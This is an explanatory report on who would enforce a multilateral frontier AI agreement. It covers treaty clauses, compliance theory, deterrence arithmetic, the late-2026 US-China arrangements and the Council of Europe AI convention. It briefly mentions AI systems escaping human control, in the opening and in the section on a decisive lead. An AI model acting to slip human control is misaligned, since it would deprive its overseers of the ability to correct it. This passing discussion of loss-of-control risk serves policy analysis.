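# Which Provisions of a Multilateral AI Agreement Would Be Enforced, and by Whom

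## What an AI agreement would require, and what it means to enforce it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. The United States and China lead in building it. Specialists worry about harms that would cross borders, such as attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and systems that humans can no longer control. The chips behind these systems also come from a supply chain that spans many countries. Researchers and campaign groups have therefore proposed several international agreements since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and adds its own, a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty is so far a list of provisions rather than a legal text, but it includes examples of most of the clauses that such agreements tend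 to contain.

Whether a multilateral AI agreement would restrain anyone depends only partly on its wording. It also depends on who may complain when a provision is broken, and whether anyone would act on the complaint and accept the burden of doing so.

### The clauses

The conditional treaty centres on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special duties begin. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers may train models above the threshold if they meet certain conditions. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would evaluate each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The developer would have to convince the institutes that the model poses no unacceptable risk. If it failed to, member states would have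 to make sure that development paused. Separate audits, which accredited private firms could carry out, would cover the developer's information security and risk management.

The treaty doesn't specify the threshold because its designers want the institutes to set and revise it. In the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at levels ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

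The table sorts the clauses into eight types. The first five examples come from the conditional treaty.

| Type of clause | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training or deployment | A model above the threshold pauses if the institutes find its risk unacceptable | The developer, on its government's order |
| Chip location and export | Buyers and sellers report transfers of AI hardware; customs and financial data serve as a check | Chip companies and customs services |
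| Declarations and incident reports | Cloud companies report how much computation their customers consume | Cloud companies |
| Inspection access | Inspectors visit data centres, as a routine or at short notice | The host government and the site's owner |
| Duty to legislate | States oblige cloud companies to establish who their customers are | Parliaments and regulators |
| Benefit sharing | States behind the frontier receive AI resources or technology as a reason to join | The leading AI states |
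| Dispute settlement | Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention settle disagreements by negotiation or other peaceful means | The states in dispute |
| Exit | A party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice, with a statement of its reasons | The state that leaves |

The conditional treaty's list of provisions omits benefit sharing, disputes and exit, though Scholefield and colleagues do discuss benefit sharing as one of the more promising ways to attract members. Incident reporting is a borderline case. They want companies to be required to report harm caused by AI, but as a national measure that could begin at once and build support for a treaty later. The chip clause tracks hardware but does not restrict trade. Under an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), an international organisation would certify states, and certified states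 would limit their trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to verify compliance, followed by remote sensing (satellite or infrared images that reveal a data centre), then on-site inspections. Tracking devices inside the chips come last because they need further research and might require owners to refit or retire hardware already in use.

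### Complying, invoking, enforcing

Invocation, enforcement and compliance are different, though people often confuse them. Suppose an agreement with a compute threshold is in force. Country A sees a large new data centre in country B on satellite images and asks the treaty's inspectors to visit. This request is an invocation, a formal appeal to a clause by someone entitled to make it. The inspectors find a training run above the threshold that no institute has audited, and the other members stop selling chips to B until the run ends. They are enforcing the agreement, which means penalising a violator, or removing its ability to violate, because of the violation. Country C complies without any enforcement because it cannot afford a training run near the threshold. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence of enforcement.

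A measure counts as enforcement only if it is imposed because of the violation. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The measure disadvantages China, but it is export policy rather than enforcement because there was no AI agreement to breach. The same restrictions would be enforcement if the United States imposed them on a state for breaking a treaty limit.

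### Who could enforce

A treaty body (the council, secretariat or conference that runs an agreement) can collect declarations, send inspectors and establish that a violation took place, but it rarely has the means to stop one. Scholefield and colleagues think an international inspectorate would be useful, mainly because it would arouse less suspicion than inspectors from a rival state, but they leave "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions" with the states.

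Drawing on earlier work on the institutes, Scholefield and colleagues note that testing a model's inner workings takes deep access and security clearances, so an institute may be able to do it only for models built in its own country. They propose that institutes recognise each other's results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, and the government that ought to order a pause would be the one with the most to lose from it. Other parties would have to decide whether to believe the result.

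If they did not believe it, they could act from outside by cutting trade with the violator, expelling it from joint projects or no longer performing their own duties towards it. The UN Security Council can also order sanctions binding on every UN member, or authorise force. But each of its five permanent members holds a veto, and two of them, the United States and China, are the states that matter most for frontier AI. The Council is therefore close to useless against either of them, though it could still act against a smaller country.

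The enforcers within a country are more familiar. Where a statute allows it, regulators can fine a company, withdraw its licence or order it to halt a training run. Courts can uphold such orders or strike them down. If the law gives them a right to sue, private litigants such as competitors, injured people and campaign groups can bring cases that officials would rather leave alone.

Chip suppliers are unusually well placed to enforce an agreement because there are few of them and a developer that cannot buy chips cannot train a large model, whatever its government thinks of the treaty. Cloud companies could likewise refuse service to a developer without a licence. But refusing to sell works only if the customer still wants to buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese firms were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they may purchase under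 US licences, while they try to build up their own supply. He also thought they were "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. If he is right on both points, chip suppliers have real power over China now but will have less later.

### How a treaty comes to bind, and what follows a breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains most of the ground rules. A state first signs a treaty, which expresses support and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the treaty's duties do not yet apply to it. The state later ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, usually after approval at home. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force, typically once a set number of states have ratified it. The United States signed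 the Vienna Convention in 1970 and never ratified it, though American officials treat many of its rules as customary law.

Conditions for entry into force can keep a treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. It has never entered into force. Scholefield and colleagues hold that their AI agreement could work only if both countries joined. Making entry into force depend on both would ensure that the agreement never operated without them, but it would also let either one block it for everybody.

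A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a clause for itself. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or the reservation would undermine the treaty's purpose.

A party commits a material breach when it repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. All the other parties, acting together, may then suspend or end the treaty in whole or in part. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own performance. The lawyers who drafted this last rule had disarmament in mind, and a limit on AI training looks much the same, because a state that holds back while its rival trains a larger model gets little from its own restraint. Suspending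 such a limit would be lawful, but it would allow more training by more states.

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a wronged state may take to induce the violator to comply. It must be proportionate, may not involve force, and has to end when the violation does. Withholding goods promised under a separate trade agreement would be an example. Refusing to sell chips that nobody had promised to sell would not be, since that is already lawful. Enforcement plans often include chips partly because a government can withhold them without first proving a breach.

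### Keeping only the parts one likes

A state can avoid a clause it dislikes without leaving the treaty by using the options available when it joins, such as reservations. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have their treaty cover both military and civilian models, but a major power could plausibly join with a reservation excluding military ones.

A state can also accept a clause in full and then narrow it in its own statutes. Treaty duties usually reach companies through implementing legislation, the domestic law that turns those duties into rules for firms and individuals. A parliament could write an exception into this law that lets the head of government turn inspectors away on national security grounds. Officials would then have a legal basis for refusing inspections that the state had accepted in the treaty.

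A party can later suspend one part of the agreement and say it will observe the rest. For instance, it might close its data centres to inspectors but promise to stay under the threshold. The other parties would then have to take its word that it was doing so.

A state can also keep quiet when another party breaks a clause. Keeping quiet requires no document or vote, avoids a quarrel, and may suit a government that plans to do the same. If every party does this, the clause stays in the text but stops working, without anyone having renounced it.

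### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States and China have a diplomatic arrangement on AI but no treaty. At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. Both governments announced the agreement, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

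The US-China dialogue on AI is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held a first round in September under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, and the next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unconfirmed whether that next round took place.

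How the channel would work is mostly unsettled. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's wording, which provides for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an incident at all, and who would be at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would still have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. VOA's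 *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted three days later that he had not said whether the channel was operating.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would be the most substantial commitment of the autumn, but VOA found it in none of the written statements released after the talks. A government that suspected a violation would therefore have no published text to invoke. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should work together to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how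 it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

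Neither the United States nor China has announced negotiations on a binding agreement for frontier AI. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The existing texts, which come from elsewhere, are the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which states can already sign, and a detailed draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

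## Why states comply with treaties, and when others punish those who do not

Scholars of treaties mostly agree that states comply with them most of the time. Simmons noted in a 1998 review of the field that even some leading realists, who think power and interest govern what states do, would admit this. Scholars disagree about why states comply. If governments take their commitments seriously, an AI agreement mainly needs clear wording and help for weaker states. But if they comply because most treaties require little of them, their good record is a poor guide to a treaty that would require two rivals to give up something they badly want.

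### Breaches that nobody planned

Abram and Antonia Chayes, lawyers who had both served in the US government, made the classic case for the first view in *On Compliance* (1993), arguing that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They admitted that this was a working assumption, because nobody can measure the general rate of compliance. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how to count one against the other. But they gave reasons for the assumption. A state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, and the negotiators will usually have adjusted the text to suit the states that do join. After that, officials follow the rule because reopening the question takes time and because bureaucracies routinely follow rules.

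Where breaches do occur, Chayes and Chayes blame vague wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Their best example of vague wording is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union could place new early-warning radars only on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which may or may not have counted as the periphery, and the United States didn't react. The Soviet Union then built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged it. A compute threshold would leave similar room for dispute, because a developer could split a large training run into several smaller ones and its government could maintain that the limit applied to each separately.

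States often fail to meet reporting duties because they lack the capacity. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their annual consumption. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not compile the figures without technical help. Rich countries fall short too. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were presumably among the countries most willing and able to control such exports.

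Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer consultation, technical assistance and greater transparency to sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They would judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable, given what the treaty protects. This approach suits incident reports and duties to legislate, where late or incomplete compliance still has some value. It suits a training limit much less well, because a clean-air treaty can survive a few violators, but a single forbidden training run might produce the system the limit was meant to prevent.

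### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but thought this did not show that enforcement was unnecessary. They compared treaties to a school orchestra's repertoire. An orchestra that gives up most of its rehearsals can still play with few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces, so the lack of mistakes does not show that rehearsals are useless. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

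On this account, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a deal. Both gain if both cut their tariffs. Each gains still more, for a while, if it cheats while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts get deeper. The wronged state can retaliate by abandoning the deal for a number of periods. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. Permanent retaliation can deter cheating on a cut of up to about 37 percent, but not on a deeper one. These figures depend on the model's payoffs and on how much states value the future (here, a gain in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same gain today), but the general result that deeper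 commitments need heavier penalties does not.

A penalty works in this model if the violator would lose at least as much from the penalty as from forgoing the violation's gains, regardless of the harm to anyone else. But the law of countermeasures requires a response to be proportionate, mainly to the injury the wronged state has suffered. If a forbidden training run would give a country enormous advantages and at first do little measurable harm to any one neighbour, a lawful countermeasure might be much too small to deter it.

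The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. SALT II, the US-Soviet agreement of 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides already planned. But the later agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this, but reply that the Soviet political system that had produced the weapons was collapsing at the time. Their reply is fair, but it still means that deep cuts have happened without penalties when one side no longer wanted an arms race.

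Their most useful case for AI concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly all owners installed them. Port officials could check a ship's certificate and detain a ship that lacked one, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was easier to monitor, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but it also carried a penalty that a port could impose cheaply and immediately. A rule about which chips a data centre may contain resembles the tank rule, while a rule about what its owners do with those chips is closer to the old discharge limit.

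### Penalties without a police force

The law professor Andrew Guzman sorts the consequences of a breach into reciprocity, retaliation and reputation in *How International Law Works* (2008). Reciprocity means that other parties stop performing their side because continuing no longer benefits them. Retaliation means that they accept some harm to themselves in order to hurt the violator. Reputation affects future deals, since a state known for breaking its word will have to offer more, or accept more intrusive checks, to get the next agreement.

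Reciprocity works best between two states. In a large treaty, a party that responds to a violation by ceasing to comply also harms the parties that kept their word. Retaliation can be aimed at the violator, but it also burdens the states that carry it out. Damage to the violator's reputation requires almost no effort from the other parties, which makes it the most dependable of the three. It is also usually the weakest, since a government that believed a training run would guarantee its security for decades would probably accept the damage.

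Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that law without police is still law. They point to the medieval church, which had few means of force and punished offenders by excommunication, shutting them out of the sacraments and the community. They call this outcasting, and argue that modern treaties work in much the same way when members deny a violator the benefits of cooperation, trade being the best-known example. Outcasting needs a benefit that the violator wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. Access to advanced chips is currently such a benefit for many countries, though a seat on an AI treaty's council probably would not be.

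Pressure can also come from inside a country. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), argues that a ratified treaty changes domestic politics by putting an issue on the agenda, giving litigants something to argue in court and helping campaigners to organise. She finds the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people have a reason to use the treaty and some chance of success. An AI agreement would be harder to enforce this way, because most of those who benefit from a training limit live abroad and may never know that they were at risk, whereas torture victims know that they have been harmed and live under the government they would sue. Domestic groups could more easily use a duty to report incidents, because concealment harms local users, employees and competitors. They would also have far more freedom to do so in the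 United States or Europe than in China.

### Two conditions

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that a treaty must be self-enforcing because no government stands above its members. This means that no member does better by leaving and no outsider does better by joining. The other members must also want to carry out any threat in the treaty when the time comes. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) finds that a treaty can hold many members only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done separately. When cooperation would add a great deal, states are also strongly tempted to stay outside and benefit from the others' efforts, so few join.

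His approach requires separate questions about the violator and the enforcer. For the violator, a simple condition captures most of what the theories have in common. A party complies when

G < p · s · L

A party is deterred from cheating when p × s × L, the loss it should expect on average, is greater than G, its gain from cheating. Here p is the probability that others detect the breach, s is the probability that somebody acts once they have detected it, and L is the loss that this action imposes on the violator, in the same units as G. If p, s or L is zero, so is the expected loss, and perfect inspections deter nobody when everyone knows that no one will respond. The condition covers only deliberate breaches. A government that breaks a rule because it lacks trained staff has not weighed its gain against its expected loss, and a higher L won't help it comply.

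An enforcer, for its part, acts when

B > C

where B is the enforcer's own benefit from restored compliance, allowing for the chance that its action fails, and C is the cost it bears by acting. The benefit to the rest of the world does not enter. The value of s in the first condition therefore depends on how the second one works out for each state, regulator or company that could respond.

This creates a free-rider problem. Suppose that ten members would each gain 3 units if a violator returned to compliance, and that whoever imposed an effective sanction would lose 8 units in total. Together the members would gain 30 and lose 8. But no single member will give up 8 to gain 3, and each would prefer that the others share the loss without it. The problem shrinks if one member has an unusually large stake, if enforcement is a small burden (as it was for port officials), or if the members have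 agreed in advance that a violation automatically triggers a penalty.

Interwar naval arms control failed at both detecting and punishing violations. The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s capped the size of warships, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, according to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

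### Three clauses worked through

The numbers in the following table are invented, and only their relative size matters. The second and third columns from the right describe the most likely single enforcer. Even where that enforcer would not punish cheating, s is above zero, because the cheater can't be certain of that and someone else might punish it.

| Clause | G | p | s | L | p · s · L | Party complies? | B | C | Enforcer acts? |
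|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-report duty | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 | No | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Chip-export ban | 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 30 | 12.6 | Yes, narrowly | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Training limit | 200 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 100 | 14 | No | 60 | 80 | No |

A government gains little by concealing an AI incident. It may avoid some embarrassment and save a national company some business. But foreigners will rarely find out, and another government has little reason to start a quarrel over one missing report. Domestic enforcement could change this. If protection for whistle-blowers raised the chance of detection, p, to 0.6, and a regulator with the power to fine raised the chance of punishment after detection, s, to 0.9, the expected loss would be 2.7 and would exceed the gain, even with the same penalty.

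The export ban forbids members to sell advanced chips to a country outside the agreement. A member that allowed such sales would earn 10 from them. Another member, which supplies its chipmaking machines, could withhold them and cause a loss of 30. The supplier would lose some business (5) but gain more from keeping the chips out of that country (8), so it would withhold the machines. This threat only narrowly deters cheating, however. If smugglers routed the chips through third countries and p fell to 0.4, the expected loss would drop to 8.4, less than the member would earn from the sales. The Iraqi purchases suggest that this could realistically happen even to exporters that intend to comply.

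The expected punishment is far too small to deter violations of the training limit. The gain from an unauthorised run is very large, and the likely enforcer would have to confront a major power that can retaliate. At the given values of p and s, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,400 to deter cheating, but the enforcers can inflict only 100. Even if detection and a response were certain, a penalty of 100 would not be enough.

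Stopping the run deters a state more than a penalty imposed afterwards, because the state also loses the gain from cheating. It keeps G only if nobody stops the run, so the left side of the condition shrinks to (1 − p · s) · G. Suppose that inspectors raise p to 0.8 and the other parties' commitment to act brings s to 0.9. The chance of being caught and stopped is then 72 percent. The state can expect a gain of 56 (28 percent of 200) and a loss of 72, so it complies. If the penalty came only after the run had finished, with the same odds, the state would weigh a gain of 200 against a loss of 72, and cheat.

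### Whether a decisive lead would put a violator out of reach

Some people think that once a state has finished a run, nobody might be able to punish it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every intellectual task, would give whoever has it complete dominance over those who don't. A state in that position could ignore sanctions and deter or defeat an attack. Both s and L would fall towards zero once the run was complete, so any penalty due after that date would not deter a violation.

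Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from this premise and conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement. If superintelligence brought a decisive military advantage, they argue, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished. A state that completed the project without being attacked would have a system able to overwhelm the world's strongest armies, and might lose control of it. That risk would be especially high because a decisive lead requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give its few operators power over their own country, threatening the democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

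They argue that governments that understood all this would face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, interpreted to match their description, are 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

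Under these payoffs, a state does better by holding back even if it trusts the other side very little. Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

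The result is very sensitive to the payoff for racing alone, though. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, a state needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it rises above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a state will race however confident it is in its rival. Whether the agreement needs enforcement therefore depends on how attractive a solo victory looks to the people in charge. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If that government considers domination by China as bad as extinction, it races. Holding back would become the safer choice only if inspections, or something else, persuaded it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent.

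Katzke and Futerman offer this example to show how a race can start, before they count the dangers of war and concentrated power. A government that believed in those dangers and took them seriously might well decide otherwise. They assume that states are rational and well informed, and note that an official commission on US-China relations recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style race for artificial general intelligence. Its members evidently thought the gain was worth the risk. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Such arguments may lower G over time by changing what leaders believe, but an agreement can't count on every leader being persuaded.

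Katzke and Futerman also rely on more enforcement than they acknowledge. They suggest that fear of conflict with a rival "may be enforcement enough". A state that holds back because it expects an attack on its data centres is responding to the threat of a severe penalty. If their premises are right, they have shown that the treaty might not need to spell out that penalty.

Punishment would come too late if progress is sudden and the lead decisive. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep up or see the gap coming, as Katzke and Futerman point out, and ordinary sanctions remain effective. Nobody can be sure in advance which it will be. An agreement that relied on early detection and a prepared response could work in both cases, whereas penalties after the fact would fail if progress is sudden, which is the case that matters most. Early detection currently looks feasible because the largest training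 runs need enormous data centres, but Katzke and Futerman caution that this could change if developers learn to spread a run over many sites or use far fewer chips.

Monitoring can also harm the state that submits to it. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it is hard to monitor a rival closely enough to be sure it is complying without learning secrets that weaken the rival. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it fully intends to stay within the limit. Katzke and Futerman think separating training centres from military computing would ease the problem at modest cost.

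### The evidence from existing treaties

Many treaties lack even a mild procedure for dealing with breaches. In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?* (2007), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half provided any way to settle disputes. Such provisions were more common where the parties had strong incentives to cheat or faced great uncertainty. Agreements without them may not need them, which fits the view that much international cooperation requires little of the parties.

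*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of whether treaties work. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounted for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that quantified the effect of a multilateral treaty, and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones.

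Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Pooled results for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security showed no measurable effect. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with a decrease. They suggest that repressive governments may have signed the convention for the diplomatic credit, since they would face little penalty for breaking it.

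Outside trade and finance, enforcement clauses were the only feature drafters control that seemed able to make a treaty more effective. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed more effective, possibly because negotiators at a large conference weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

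These findings favour Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, but less strongly than they appear to, because states choose which treaties to join and which clauses to write. Governments that agree to penalties may already be unusually committed to complying, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. Koremenos's work suggests that strong clauses may instead go into treaties where cheating is most tempting, and this would make them look less effective. The same doubt applies to trade agreements, since states that join them may have been opening their markets anyway.

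The team's definition of enforcement is also somewhat unclear. Its plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, published before the results, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. Public criticism is a much milder measure than the loss of chip supplies. To compare very different outcomes, the team converted them into Z-statistics, which measure how far an estimate is from zero relative to its margin of error. A small effect can score higher than a large one if its sample is much bigger, so the pooled scores are a poor guide to how much a treaty achieved.

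Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signature, and smaller ones from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may influence governments by changing what officials regard as normal. It is equally possible that states sign after deciding to change course.

The synthesis's greatest gap for frontier AI is that it excludes agreements between two countries, including the US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on nuclear arms, which are the nearest precedent for a bargain between the United States and China. Its result on transparency also may not carry over to an AI agreement. Transparency raises p, but a higher p deters nobody if s is close to zero, as it often is in human rights and environmental treaties. Inspections could therefore have shown no effect in those fields and still be indispensable in an agreement whose members were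 prepared to act on what the inspectors found.

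## The Council of Europe AI convention: obligations that parties can choose

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title adds human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first binding multilateral treaty on AI. It is a human rights treaty, a type for which Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect. Governments negotiated it at the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU and eleven states from outside the organisation took part, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China. The treaty obliges parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It contains no compute threshold, international inspections or penalties.

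The drafters explained each article in a report that the Council of Europe (2024) released with the treaty. This explanatory report is good evidence of what the negotiators meant and how much freedom they wanted to keep, although it isn't an authoritative interpretation.

### One ratification out of five

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed the same totals in late October. Even if the other four ratifications had arrived in December, the convention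 could not have bound anyone before 1 April 2027.

Several web pages wrongly describe the treaty as in force or about to be. Werner (2024) wrote in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect that November. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed it, and France has not signed separately from the EU. The Council of Europe lists the EU under "Parties" on its web page, using the word more loosely than this report does, since the convention does not yet bind the EU either.

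No EU member state has signed in its own name, and none needs to, because EU law makes the Union's treaties binding on all 27. The three ratifications that the convention needs from Council of Europe members will therefore probably come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Andorra and San Marino. The convention could enter into force without any state that leads in frontier AI, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty cannot do so until all 44 states it names have ratified it. China could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

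### Governments in full, companies by choice

Article 3 sets the scope of the convention. A party must apply the whole convention to the AI activities of its public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. The rule covers, for example, a police force that uses facial recognition and a contractor that uses AI to run a city's welfare system.

For other private activity, paragraph 1(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The party can apply the convention's main duties (Chapters II to VI) to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The drafters accept in the explanatory report that these measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. An American government that ratified the convention could conceivably offer the voluntary White House Accord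 as its measure, though it would have to explain how internal controls and an auditor protect human rights. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which the states negotiated.

Article 3 then excludes three areas. The convention does not cover national defence, which is also outside the Council of Europe's remit. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The drafters meant this exclusion to depend on the activity rather than the system, so if an intelligence agency and a tax office used the same software, the convention would still cover the tax office's use. The convention also excludes research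 and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### How much frontier training remains

Because of these exclusions, the convention covers very little frontier training. A company that trains a new model is doing research and development on a system that nobody outside the company can use yet, so even an enormous training run in a closed data centre would probably fall outside the convention, however dangerous the resulting system might be. The convention would probably apply if the company tested the unreleased model on real job applications. Governments could keep their own projects out by running them as defence or national security work.

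Once a system is released, the convention covers more of the work that went into it. The drafters expect systems that emerge from research to comply in principle, "including in regard to their design and development". A regulator could therefore ask how a company had trained a model that was already on sale. But a limit on training has to take effect before the run finishes, because after that the developer already has the model. It is also unclear when a system becomes available for use. A company whose own engineers used a model for months before it went on sale could argue that the research exclusion still applied during that time.

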